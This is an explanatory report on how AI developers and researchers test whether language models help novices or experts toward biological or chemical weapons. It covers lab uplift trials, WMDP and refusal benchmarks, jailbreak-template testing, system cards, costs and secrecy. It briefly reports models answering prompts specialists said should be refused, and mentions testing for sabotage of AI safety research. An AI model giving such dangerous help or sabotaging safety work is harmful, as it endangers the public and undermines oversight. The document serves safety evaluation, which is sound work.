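A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design. It also considered whether publication could help an attacker, and the paper could not come out without its approval. A biosafety committee and an ethics board approved the protocol. Trained safety officers watched the participants throughout, which was necessary because people with almost no laboratory experience were teaching themselves to handle human cells.

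Measuring the results also required people who could do the lab work themselves. Scientists decided whether each sample met the standard, and staff checked the participants' DNA sequences against the targets. The threshold for virus production was based on the staff's own lab results, which were a better guide than the forecasts. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups. Three outside adjudicators, also blind to the groups, decided who had attended enough sessions to be included in the secondary analysis.

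Hong and colleagues thank staff at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with the trial's design and operations. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta therefore had some part in the most rigorous laboratory trial to date without having to build a laboratory or recruit 153 novices. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

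### Why high test scores did not carry over

The participants could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that models of the same generation multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer on computer-based tasks by about four. Little of this benefit carried over to the participants' work in the laboratory.

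Tacit knowledge is an obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. A video can show how a healthy culture looks or how to hold a pipette, which is hard to convey in a chat. Yet more than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher. They evidently learned much of what the skill requires from video and repeated practice.

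Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, recalls in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The problem was worst in molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before they could start. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the controls, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

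Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later studied the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by SecureBio with researchers from RAND. On the original count, 56 of the 77 assisted participants had asked for the correct DNA, and only 12 of them made both plasmids. The study found that many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had taken a workable plan to the bench on their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

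Of the 77 assisted participants, 60 got as far as requesting materials. If the models had given all 60 the right plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 participants (32% of the 77) would have made both plasmids. That is twice as many as did, and well above the controls' 18% success rate. The estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work. Still, a large part of the difficulty was in work done at a desk, and models improve quickly at that kind of work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts.

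Poor use of the models may also have contributed. Two in five assisted participants never uploaded an image, though a troubleshooter would want to see a photograph of a failing culture. Novices may also not know which follow-up questions to ask, whereas experts write benchmark questions and use the correct terms. But Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of the models nor more uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. By the eighth week, participants with models found them less helpful than they had in the second week, while the controls, who had none, had become more convinced that models would have been useful.

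*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio in October 2026 by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, argues more broadly that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. The trial's cell culture results fit this view. Its other results fit less well, since more than 80% of each group failed at virus production, even though the virus used was simpler to make than influenza. For most people working for eight weeks without a teacher, inexperience was still a serious obstacle, though it was a much weaker one for the few who finished everything.

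A robot might also take over some of the manual work, and the user would not need steady hands for those steps. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, a model wrote instructions for a pipetting robot to assemble DNA. All three experiments worked, and sequencing confirmed the product. The model did better in the real laboratory than in simulation, where it did not always check its own work. In the laboratory, it saw the error message whenever its code failed to run, and it fixed the fault in one revision. Three successes with a routine procedure are weak evidence about harder work, and no novices took part.

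### What the trial left out

Some of the omissions made the trial easier than a real attempt would be. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, while an attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Each task was separate, so participants did not have to use what they had made in one task for the next, and the cloning task was simpler than ordinary cloning. Completing all three core tasks therefore does not show that a person could make a virus from start to finish.

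Other restrictions made the task harder. Participants could not work for more than 156 hours, study in the evenings, or ask a friend or an online forum for advice, all of which an attacker could do. They also worked alone, so the trial did not test small groups whose members have different skills.

The order of the tasks also makes the results harder to interpret. People could not attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, and RNA measurement became available only in the 23rd session. A low success rate on a later task therefore partly reflects how many people reached it and how much time they had left. If models helped more people through cell culture, some of the assisted group's lead in virus production could come from that earlier success.

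The models are the most dated part of the trial. Participants got GPT-5 only on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end, and both are now more than a year old. Few participants were skilled users of AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Luca Righetti, another senior author, similarly argues in his essay for METR that a trial measures what a model can do together with its users' ability to get help from it. People may take months to learn to use a new model well or to build tools around it.

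### Newer models and experienced participants

No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial since February 2026. Reflection reported in November that it was in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models, but gave no results. The best laboratory evidence on novices therefore still comes from models released in mid-2025.

No published laboratory trial seems to have measured uplift among people with real bench experience yet. Anthropic's trials with PhD biologists ended with a written protocol, and SecureBio's specialists questioned models without carrying out the experiments. Yet many of Active Site's novices failed because they followed wrong advice that an experienced biologist might have caught.

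Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* suggests that the same method could extend to PhD students, and to other skills such as chemical synthesis. But the tasks would have to change, because a trained biologist could probably keep cells alive through three transfers without help. Both groups would then succeed, and the trial would show no uplift. Researchers could instead measure speed and the number of failed attempts, as Active Site did alongside its main outcome, or set a much harder task.

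Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run. The teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is new research, because there is no established protocol or known result to compare with. A task that challenges a team of virologists is also likely to resemble dangerous work more closely than growing cells or diluting dye does, so safety and publication reviewers would have more to decide before the trial began.

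## What has been tested for chemical weapons

The laboratory trials at Los Alamos and Active Site and the planning trials by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic were all about biology. The companies' frameworks also cover chemical weapons, usually under the same threshold as biological ones. The published evidence on chemistry consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, refusal tests and the opinions of a few specialists.

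### Why a virologist cannot stand in for a chemist

Viruses and bacteria multiply, so a biologist who can keep a small culture alive can grow more from it. Chemicals do not multiply. A chemist has to make the full amount and loses some of it at every step. Suppose a harmless dye takes five steps to make. A practised chemist keeps 90% of the material at each step and a beginner keeps 50%. They end up with:

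0.9⁵ ≈ 59% and 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

The beginner needs about 19 times as much starting material for the same result, which means larger purchases and more chances for a supplier to ask questions. Larger batches can also cause problems such as overheating, because they lose heat more slowly than small ones. A virologist marking a written plan would have little reason to know which yields are realistic or where a larger batch would go wrong.

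The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, set up a working group to study AI. Its 15 members come from universities, the chemical and technology industries and the OPCW's own scientific board. The group's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the traditional barriers to making chemical weapons as a lack of tacit knowledge about troubleshooting, optimisation and scale-up, and limited access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains. Tacit knowledge matters in biology too, but the skills are different, so someone who can recognise an unhealthy cell culture can't necessarily tell why a reaction has turned brown.

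The supply controls also differ. Screening DNA orders is an important checkpoint in biology. In chemistry, governments control listed chemicals and declare activities involving them to the OPCW. A security analyst who knows one system well may misjudge how easily an attacker could get past the other.

Experience with chemical weapons is concentrated in fewer places than experience with dangerous viruses. Medical researchers study dangerous viruses because they cause natural disease, but nerve agents have almost no peaceful use, and few university chemists have ever handled one. Much of the experience is in defence laboratories and in the laboratories that help verify the Chemical Weapons Convention. One of these, VERIFIN in Helsinki, hosted a meeting of chemical forensics specialists in June 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025).

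### What the chemistry tests measure

The most widely reported chemistry test is the chemical part of WMDP, the multiple-choice set that specialists wrote to approximate hazardous knowledge. It has 408 questions, while the biology part has 1,273. Krishna and colleagues tested three Amazon models on both parts, and Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for Meta's models and several rivals.

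| Model | Tested by | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0 Pro | Amazon | 82% | 63% |
| Nova Premier | Amazon | 84% | 66% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Amazon | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | Meta | 88.7% | 81.0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Meta | 90.3% | 87.2% |

Meta cites an expert baseline of about 60% on a subset of WMDP questions, so even the weakest of these models is probably at or above specialist level on this kind of recall. The chemistry set is also too small to separate the best models. With 408 questions, a score near 87% has a margin of error of about three points either way, and Muse Spark Contemplating leads Muse Spark by six or seven questions.

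The larger gap is in troubleshooting. Amazon's automated suite and Meta's scorecard both test whether a model can work out why an experiment failed, but only in biology. The chemistry scores therefore provide little information about the first barrier on the OPCW group's list.

Amazon's second chemistry test, Chem-Vision, uses pictures. Specialists collected 105 chemicals, classed each as dangerous, safe or contested, and paired them with drawings of their molecular structure, some deliberately of poor quality. For each chemical they wrote prompts that probe the boundary between acceptable and dangerous requests, along with correct answers for the safe prompts and criteria for refusing the dangerous ones. The model has to recognise the chemical, assess the hazard, decide whether to answer and, if it answers, get the chemistry right.

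It makes sense to test drawings of molecules, because a filter that looks for the names of chemicals would miss them. Small errors also matter, since the drawings of ethanol, the alcohol in wine, and methanol, which can blind people, differ by one short line. Sorting the contested cases takes a chemist who knows a compound's uses as well as its effects.

Krishna and colleagues found that Nova 2.0 Lite's accuracy was between those of the two older models, and that it handled dangerous requests more safely than Nova Premier. The test checks answers as well as refusals, so a developer can learn more from it than from a refusal score. But a model that answers a dangerous prompt may have misread the drawing, or may have recognised the chemical and answered anyway, and those faults need different fixes. A correct answer about a molecule also doesn't show that the model could help someone make it.

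Meta built a separate refusal test for chemical weapons, with requests about development, procurement, production, devices, security and evading regulators. Muse Spark Contemplating refused 99.8% of these requests in English. It also refused at least 99.6% under each of five standard jailbreaks, although these used fixed templates that did not adapt to the model's replies.

Every model that Meta compared refused more often on this test than on BioTIER, SecureBio's biological refusal test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96.6% of the chemical requests and 61.5% of the biological ones. Developers may have trained their models harder to refuse chemical requests, but it is at least as likely that Meta's chemical requests are more blatant. Outsiders can't check because the test is internal.

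### What the system cards report

Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. It said it prioritised biological risks, monitored chemical ones and relied on partners to assess them. It named the US nuclear security agency as its partner for nuclear and radiological testing, but in its short section on chemical risks it named no partner and gave no results. The UK AI Security Institute tested a preview of the model, but the findings Anthropic quotes are about sabotage of AI safety research, not chemical risks.

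By September 2026 there was a little evidence on chemical weapons risk. Three chemistry experts worked with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help on Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale. Two gave it a 3, judging it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

Taken at face value, the chemists' median of 3 means that the model helps more with chemical weapons than with biological ones, while their average of 2 would mean that it helps about equally with both. Leaving out the sceptic raises the average to 3, and leaving out either of the others lowers it to 1.5. Anthropic does not explain the split. The sceptic may have worked on a harder part of the problem, asked worse questions or simply known more. Having more chemists work on the same scenarios could settle it, at modest expense for a company that recruits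 dozens of people for biology.

All of Anthropic's automated tests for Mythos 5.1 were biological, covering virology, DNA screening, RNA design and the protein shells of viruses. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the newest automated test for the company's upper threshold, the RNA task, dates from May 2026.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, lists ten evaluations under "Biological and Chemical", none of them about chemistry. Even the threshold has sometimes been worded only in terms of biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) places the model at the "High" level for the joint domain as a precaution, and describes that level as meaningful help for a novice in creating "severe biological harm".

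Amazon's study with Nemesys Insights is the clearest candidate for a controlled human trial with a chemical result. It found that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the risk threshold for chemistry. Krishna and colleagues report this in a single sentence that also covers biological and nuclear weapons, and they give no figures, so readers can't tell whether participants with the model did slightly better, no better, or worse at chemistry than those without it, or how precise the estimate was.

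The OPCW's working group did not test models or run trials either. It met from January to December 2025, heard 26 presentations and reviewed published research. It concluded that AI tools that work backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients can lower the barriers to planning a synthesis and save time. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues altered a commercial drug-discovery model, which then proposed tens of thousands of molecules it predicted to be highly toxic. The experiment shows that software can search for dangerous molecules, but proposing a molecule is far from making it, and the experiment did not compare people with and without the tool.

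The group suggests that vendors of chemical planning tools could run "red-flag" evaluations before release, an idea it borrowed from a proposal about biological models. It made 16 recommendations, none of them for an uplift trial. The closest is for "targeted exercises to explore real-world use cases" of automated laboratories. The OPCW may not be ready to run an uplift trial itself, since the group also advised it to hire data scientists and software engineers.

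### What a trial may legally make

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. These purposes include industry, medicine, peaceful research and protection against chemical weapons. The strictest list, Schedule 1, includes chemicals that armies have used as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. Countries may allow people to make these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in small total amounts and under special rules. The treaty binds governments and requires them to pass criminal laws that apply its bans to people and companies.

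A defence laboratory can therefore make small amounts of a listed chemical to test a gas mask or a detector. Letting novices make one to find out whether a chatbot helps would be much harder to justify, and a safety committee would have good reason to refuse even if lawyers did not object. Planning trials avoid most of this problem because nobody makes a chemical, though the organisers still have to keep the plans secret.

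Laboratory trials would therefore have to use proxy tasks. Organisers could ask novices to make aspirin, a routine student exercise, without a recipe. They could then measure yield and purity with instruments, much as Active Site counted living cells. They could also test troubleshooting by supplying a recipe with a mistake in it, and scale-up by asking for a larger batch.

Choosing a good proxy task is difficult and would require a weapons chemist. A task that closely resembles the real chemistry might teach participants something dangerous, while a distant one would measure only general competence. Harmless proxies also work less well in chemistry than in biology. Active Site could use a harmless virus that needs many of the same techniques as a dangerous one, but in chemistry the molecule itself is the hazard, and people making aspirin don't have to protect themselves from their product.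 A trial with a harmless molecule would leave out that need for protection, which is one of the obstacles most likely to stop an amateur, and could make success look easier than it is.

A trial that measures only what novices can do with their own hands could also understate the risk, because novices might order experiments from a "cloud laboratory" that does not check its customers and their requests. The OPCW group describes cloud laboratories as services where a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiment. It cites a RAND count of 15 organisations that offer such services.

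### Whether one threshold can cover both

OpenAI says it prioritizes biological evaluations, and uses them as indicators for both biological and chemical risk, because biological threats are potentially more severe. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its priorities in 2025, saying it focused on the risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics.

A disease can spread far beyond the place where someone released it, while the harm from a chemical is limited by the amount used. That is a good reason to spend more on biology, but it has no bearing on whether a model's biology score predicts its ability in chemistry.

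Amazon's figures show how that prediction can fail. Nova 2.0 Lite scored the same as Nova 1.0 Pro on WMDP's biology questions but eight points higher on its chemistry questions, so a developer that tracked only biology would have missed the increase. It scored below Nova Premier in biology and above it in chemistry. Eight points is more than chance would easily explain on a set of this size, although Krishna and colleagues used Nova 2.0 Lite's best result from several settings, which slightly inflates its score.

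How much this matters depends on whether the model is judged to cross the joint threshold. If it crosses because of its biological capabilities, and the safeguards cover both fields, the company applies chemical safeguards without having needed chemical evidence to justify them, which errs on the side of caution. Meta is in this position, having judged that its model without safeguards could pose a high risk for "Chemical and/or Biological" weapons.

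OpenAI based its decision not to apply its highest safeguards to Astra on four tests of predicting how proteins and viruses behave. Those results give some reassurance about the risk of a new pathogen but almost none about the risk of a new toxic chemical. Amazon also has a single CBRN threshold, but its study assessed each kind of weapon separately and found an improvement in radiological planning that a combined score might have hidden.

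## What limits the supply of testing: people, time and secrecy

Companies cannot always get the biological and chemical risk tests they want before releasing a model. People who have run uplift trials describe problems beyond a shortage of virologists, chemists and weapons specialists. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, argued in a February 2026 essay for METR that the main barrier to more trials is talent, "especially excellent ops", meaning people who can organise and run them.

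Whether Righetti is right depends on the kind of test. Every test needs some mix of specialists to design and mark it, experienced people to take part, managers with a laboratory, and time before release.

### What a laboratory trial costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cost $0.4 million, or about $1,240 a question, and that LAB-Bench, the predecessor of *LABBench2*, cost $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a question set on each new model, whereas a trial needs new participants every time. But Righetti points out that models now beat most question sets within months, and the sets then no longer help rule out risk. The yearly costs of question sets and trials are therefore closer than they first appear.

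By a rough calculation, participants' pay takes up a third of the 2025 budget. Active Site's *Research Protocol Technician*, an advertisement for an eight-week post in autumn 2026, offers $26.25 an hour plus a bonus. At that hourly rate, 156 hours of work would cost $4,095 a person, or about $627,000 for 153 people.

The trial was too small, however, to detect a doubling of the success rate. That would take about 690 people, 537 more than took part. Their hourly pay would add $2.2 million, bringing the cost to at least $4.1 million. Amazon, Microsoft or Meta could easily afford that, which supports Righetti's view that money is not the main obstacle. Laboratory space would be harder to find. A laboratory that handles 153 people at a time would need four or five eight-week rounds, and the models would change between rounds.

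### Whether operations staff are scarcer than biologists

Active Site's staff had to keep two groups in separate rooms, in morning and afternoon shifts, for eight weeks. They also had to block every chatbot they knew of and move samples without revealing who had made them. A lapse could have spoiled the result even if the biology was sound. If many controls had secretly used chatbots, for instance, the two groups' results would have looked misleadingly similar. Hong and colleagues report that four of the 76 controls admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and that excluding them did not change the conclusions.

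Few people have much practice running uplift studies. Ten of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had worked on only one, and in later rounds they often recommended people who were already on the researchers' list. Paskov and colleagues also found that teams keep reinventing methods because they share so little infrastructure. Active Site advertised for its first chief of staff only after its large trial. Its *Chief of Staff* advertisement lists recruiting and screening participants among the duties, and experience in biosecurity as optional.

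Righetti's essay is partly a recruitment pitch, since it also advertises jobs at Active Site. The organisation's other hiring suggests that it also needs biologists. *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026*, a biosecurity newsletter (Tessa and Anemone, 2026), lists eight recent arrivals there, including three associate scientists and one laboratory operations manager. Even the operations work is partly scientific, since the job listed on Built In Boston's *Active Site* page includes measuring whether cells are alive as well as supervising participants and disposing of waste. *Active Site is hiring a research associate* describes a job that involves trying out the tasks, making the DNA and cells for them, and testing the samples that participants hand in.

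These jobs require ordinary bench skills, which are much more common than experience with dangerous viruses. Righetti's claim is therefore plausible for a trial with novices. The rarer specialists mainly advise on the design and review the results before publication, so a few of them can support a large trial.

But better operations alone would not have stopped the designers from overestimating how many novices would finish. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, which would need a biologist to adjust the tasks and a manager to recruit more novices. This makes the need for biology skills hard to separate from the need for management skills.

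### Why trials with experts stay small

Active Site found its novices through advertisements at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston. An employed virologist is unlikely to answer such an advertisement or be free for 39 half-days. Specialists in other fields are also hard to recruit. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues used law students as participants in a study of legal work because practising lawyers cost too much.

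The arithmetic shows what small groups cost in precision. When specialists score written plans, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the numbers of people with and without the model, and the result is in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much scores vary from person to person. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview had 12 biologists with the model and six without, which gives 2.8 × √(1/12 + 1/6) = 1.4. With a difference that large, the average biologist with the model would outscore about 92% of those without it. A trial of this size can detect a very large improvement but would often miss a moderate one.

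To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula requires 63 people in each group. If all 126 spent 16 hours on a protocol, as Anthropic's biologists did, they would use about 2,000 hours of PhD-level time, or one person's full working year. If each protocol were then rated four times, as in Amazon's study, and each rating took two hours, marking would add another 1,000 hours from people who know the field even better.

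If the standard deviation of experts' scores is 1.5 times that of students', detecting the same improvement takes 2.25 times as many people. A crossover design, in which each expert works both with and without the model, would reduce the number needed.

Laboratory work takes longer still. Effective Altruism's *Synthetic Biology Associate* advertisement offered undergraduates and recent graduates with laboratory experience $30 an hour to assemble genes with AI tools, for 25 hours a week over 16 weeks. The job was in Kendall Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Active Site has its laboratory. Each person would earn $12,000, so a trial with 126 of them would cost about $1.5 million in pay alone, and they would still have far less experience than a working virologist. MATS's *Active Site* page, written for applicants to a research training programme, lists expert uplift only as an area that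 Active Site is considering.

Domain expertise is the bottleneck for these trials. The participants, task writers and markers all have to come from the same small group of people, and nobody who takes part in a trial can mark its plans.

### Trials take longer than releases

Righetti writes that companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. SecureBio, for example, received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its launch. The Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory alone, and four new frontier models came out during that time. Its results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

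Reading the transcripts in detail took even longer. Righetti had asked how anyone would get through hundreds of pages to find where the models gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis in November 2026, more than 14 months after the trial ended. By then, newer models no longer made several of the mistakes the researchers had found.

Planning trials fit a release schedule better, since the writing can take less than a week. A company can also start early by testing an unfinished version of the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but later training may change what the model can do. Outside researchers may not know which version they are testing. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, and found that the earlier version was no longer available. A developer can avoid this by keeping one version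 unchanged until the trial ends.

### What secrecy adds

A realistic planning trial produces plans that could help an attacker, and gives participants practice in writing them. Organisers therefore have to check people's backgrounds and control who can read or copy the plans. These precautions rule out open recruitment like Active Site's and add weeks to a schedule that may be only three weeks long.

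Some of the most useful knowledge, particularly from past weapons programmes, is also classified. In the United States, access requires a government security clearance. Clearances normally go only to citizens, and an agency or approved contractor has to sponsor the applicant. A company therefore cannot simply hire a university chemist and show them a defence laboratory's classified work. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many otherwise suitable specialists this excludes, but it must matter most for chemical weapons, because so much of the experience is in defence laboratories.

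Classification also limits what a tester can tell the developer. Suppose a cleared chemist reads 200 of a model's answers and sees that one contains a correct detail that the government keeps secret. Pointing out that answer to people without clearance would confirm the secret to them, so the chemist may be able to say only that the model is a concern. The developer's scientists then have to fix a fault they can't identify, and they can't check whether the chemist was right. A company can get some of its staff cleared, but those staff can't explain the finding to the uncleared colleagues who train the model.

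Secrecy for commercial or safety reasons is less strict, but it also slows the work. Such concerns meant that three of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed were never likely to be published. One interviewee complained that reports on new models often omit whether participants had a day or a week for the task. The next team to design a trial must then find out for itself how long people need.

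Reviewing test material before publication also takes time. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced that Nemesys Insights, later Amazon's contractor, had finished a set of about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. The data and papers were awaiting a review of whether they could help an attacker. That review was still pending six months later, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

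The Forum has proposed a partial remedy: sorting details into three levels, one for the public, one for trusted experts and one that stays private. This would help other evaluators learn from past trials, but it wouldn't make classified information available.

### Ways to increase the supply

Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, independently of model releases. Each would test several models together, and the results would show how far to trust the faster tests that companies run in between. If a trial found more uplift than expected, developers would tighten the safeguards on models already in use.

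That means accepting a higher risk for some months, which Righetti thinks may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can reverse the release. This approach does not work for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies. The wait could also be longer than six months. If a model came out just after one trial began, its results would take about 14 months: six until the next trial, two for the laboratory work and, at the 2025 pace, six more for the results.

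Active Site may already be working to a schedule like this. It advertised an eight-week term for summer 2026, during which participants could not take other jobs that gave them laboratory experience. The autumn term ran from 24 September to 20 November, and applicants were told that they would work "with or without an AI". The terms look like two more trials with novices in a single year.

Two trials a year at the 2025 price would cost $3.8 million. The companies could share this through the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each would pay about $630,000 a year. The Forum has done this on a smaller scale by funding the 2025 trial with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. It also supported the VCT through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several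 philanthropists.

The Forum would need more money to pay for regular trials. Its own revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million. By the end of that year, the fund had awarded about $9.2 million in 23 grants that averaged $400,000. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrow research projects.

When companies pool money for testing, they also gain a say in tests of their own products. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board that authorised publication of the 2025 trial, which had ten members according to Active Site. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the trial's design. However, the trial's main result was fairly reassuring, so the arrangement has not yet been tried with an alarming one.

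Much larger sums are now available in Britain. The government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Only part of this money will go to preventing misuse, since the lab also aims to speed up medical research. If Righetti is right about the shortage of managers, the lab will compete with Active Site for them.

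Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies also plan a body that would set rules for testing before release and certify outside auditors. Certification could spare each company from checking the same auditors separately, but it would not train new ones, and strict rules could reduce the number available at first.

AI models could take over some of the work. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using AI agents in place of participants in pilot runs, to find confusing instructions or unintended shortcuts before people take part. This would save managers time, though an agent cannot show how often a beginner's cells will die. Models could also do a first round of marking, but AI judges have overrated dangerous answers compared with specialists, so specialists would still have to check many of the marks.

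Writing new tests is harder to delegate, because the most demanding ones now rely on unpublished laboratory results. SecureBio built one such test, Predictive Bio-Bench, for CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. Tessa and Anemone report that SecureBio had finished it by June 2026 and was still asking researchers for more unpublished data.

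## How Amazon bought biological testing from a contractor

Amazon dealt with the shortage of specialists by hiring a contractor, Nemesys Insights, to run the human evaluation of CBRN risks for its Nova models. Amazon's own staff ran the automated benchmarks and the hands-on cybersecurity tests. Two safety reports on the models, from July 2025 and January 2026, describe much the same arrangement.

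### Which tests Amazon kept

The first report, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, covers the company's most capable model at the time. Amazon tested it for three dangers and divided the work as follows:

| Danger | Automated tests | Human evaluation | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Amazon | Nemesys Insights | Nemesys Insights |
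| Cyberattacks | Amazon | Amazon's security teams | None named |
| AI that automates AI research | Amazon | METR, from Amazon's transcripts | METR |

Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, so it already employs people whose job is to break into computer systems. These employees tried to get Amazon's AI model Nova Premier to help write malware and find unknown flaws in software. For the next model, Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon's testers used practice networks from Hack The Box, a security-training company. They let the model work alone, gave it extra context where it failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova 2.0 Lite improved on a human baseline in cloud security by less than 10%. Amazon's main business gives it no similar reason to employ people who know how biological weapons work.

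Amazon can also check a cyber result more easily than a biological one. In many of its automated cyber tests, a model succeeds if it produces a string of text hidden inside a system. An engineer can confirm this in seconds and then read the log to see how the model did it. Both reports describe such attempts at length, but the human CBRN evaluation gets two paragraphs in the first report and one in the second. Some of that brevity is sensible, since details could help an attacker, but it means readers must rely on a summary of other people's opinions.

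Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* says that severe risks require specialised evaluation methods. In an entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says it works with specialist firms and academics on CBRN red-teaming. Nemesys is the only one of these partners that either Nova report names.

### Who works at Nemesys Insights

Gary Ackerman, the lead author of Nemesys's published work, has a doctorate in war studies and also teaches at the University at Albany in New York State. He studies how terrorists choose and use weapons, particularly CBRN weapons, according to the university's *Gary Ackerman* page. He co-founded the university's Center for Advanced Red Teaming and has led more than ten large government-sponsored projects in five years, according to the university's *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*. SUNY's *Gary Ackerman* profile lists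 joint projects with Brandon Behlendorf, another Nemesys author, on red-teaming and weapons of mass destruction.

These are the qualifications of a security analyst, and Nemesys recruited outsiders for the biology. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the start of work on a set of test prompts about bacterial weapons. Ten biosecurity specialists helped map the steps of an attack. Their past and present employers included the FBI, a medical school and a university institute of microbiology. Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical training in biology, such as graduate students, then wrote questions that an attacker might ask. Amateurs took part because they ask different questions from experts.

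*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which fifteen more outside specialists marked a model's answers. Nine of the ten people who wrote it work for Nemesys. The paper doesn't give their qualifications, so some may be scientists, but the published work suggests that Nemesys mainly supplies threat analysis and study management and hires laboratory experts for each project. Amazon was therefore buying access to specialists whom Nemesys also had to find.

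Amazon's competitors helped pay for Nemesys's methods through the AI Safety Fund, which supported the bacterial prompts. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed Nemesys again, this time for a benchmark and a human uplift study.

Nemesys staff write that in earlier experiments, leading models gave large amounts of operational help in biological attack scenarios. The staff cannot describe those experiments or name who commissioned them because of non-disclosure terms and security concerns.

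### What three specialists thought of Nova Premier's answers

For Nova Premier, Nemesys chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering a weapon. It left out any question that appeared word for word in the WMDP benchmark, because the model might have seen the answer. Three specialists scored each response from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety. Krishna and colleagues call the scoring blind but don't explain what the specialists could not see. Since there was only one model and no comparison group, "blind" may just mean that the specialists did not see each other's scores.

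The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that specialists had marked as ones it should definitely refuse. Amazon reports this as a false-negative rate of 61%, which implies that the specialists had marked about 72 prompts that way (44 ÷ 0.61). If so, the model refused or partly deflected 28 of those 72 prompts, or 39%, and 14 of the other 48, or 29%. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the results give little evidence that the safeguards distinguished the worst requests from the rest. However, some of the other 48 may also have been risky.

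Amazon published only the average scores for the direct answers. In its pilot, Nemesys used the same three measures to test an unnamed open-source model and set two levels of concern, one for a cautious developer and one for a developer willing to accept more risk.

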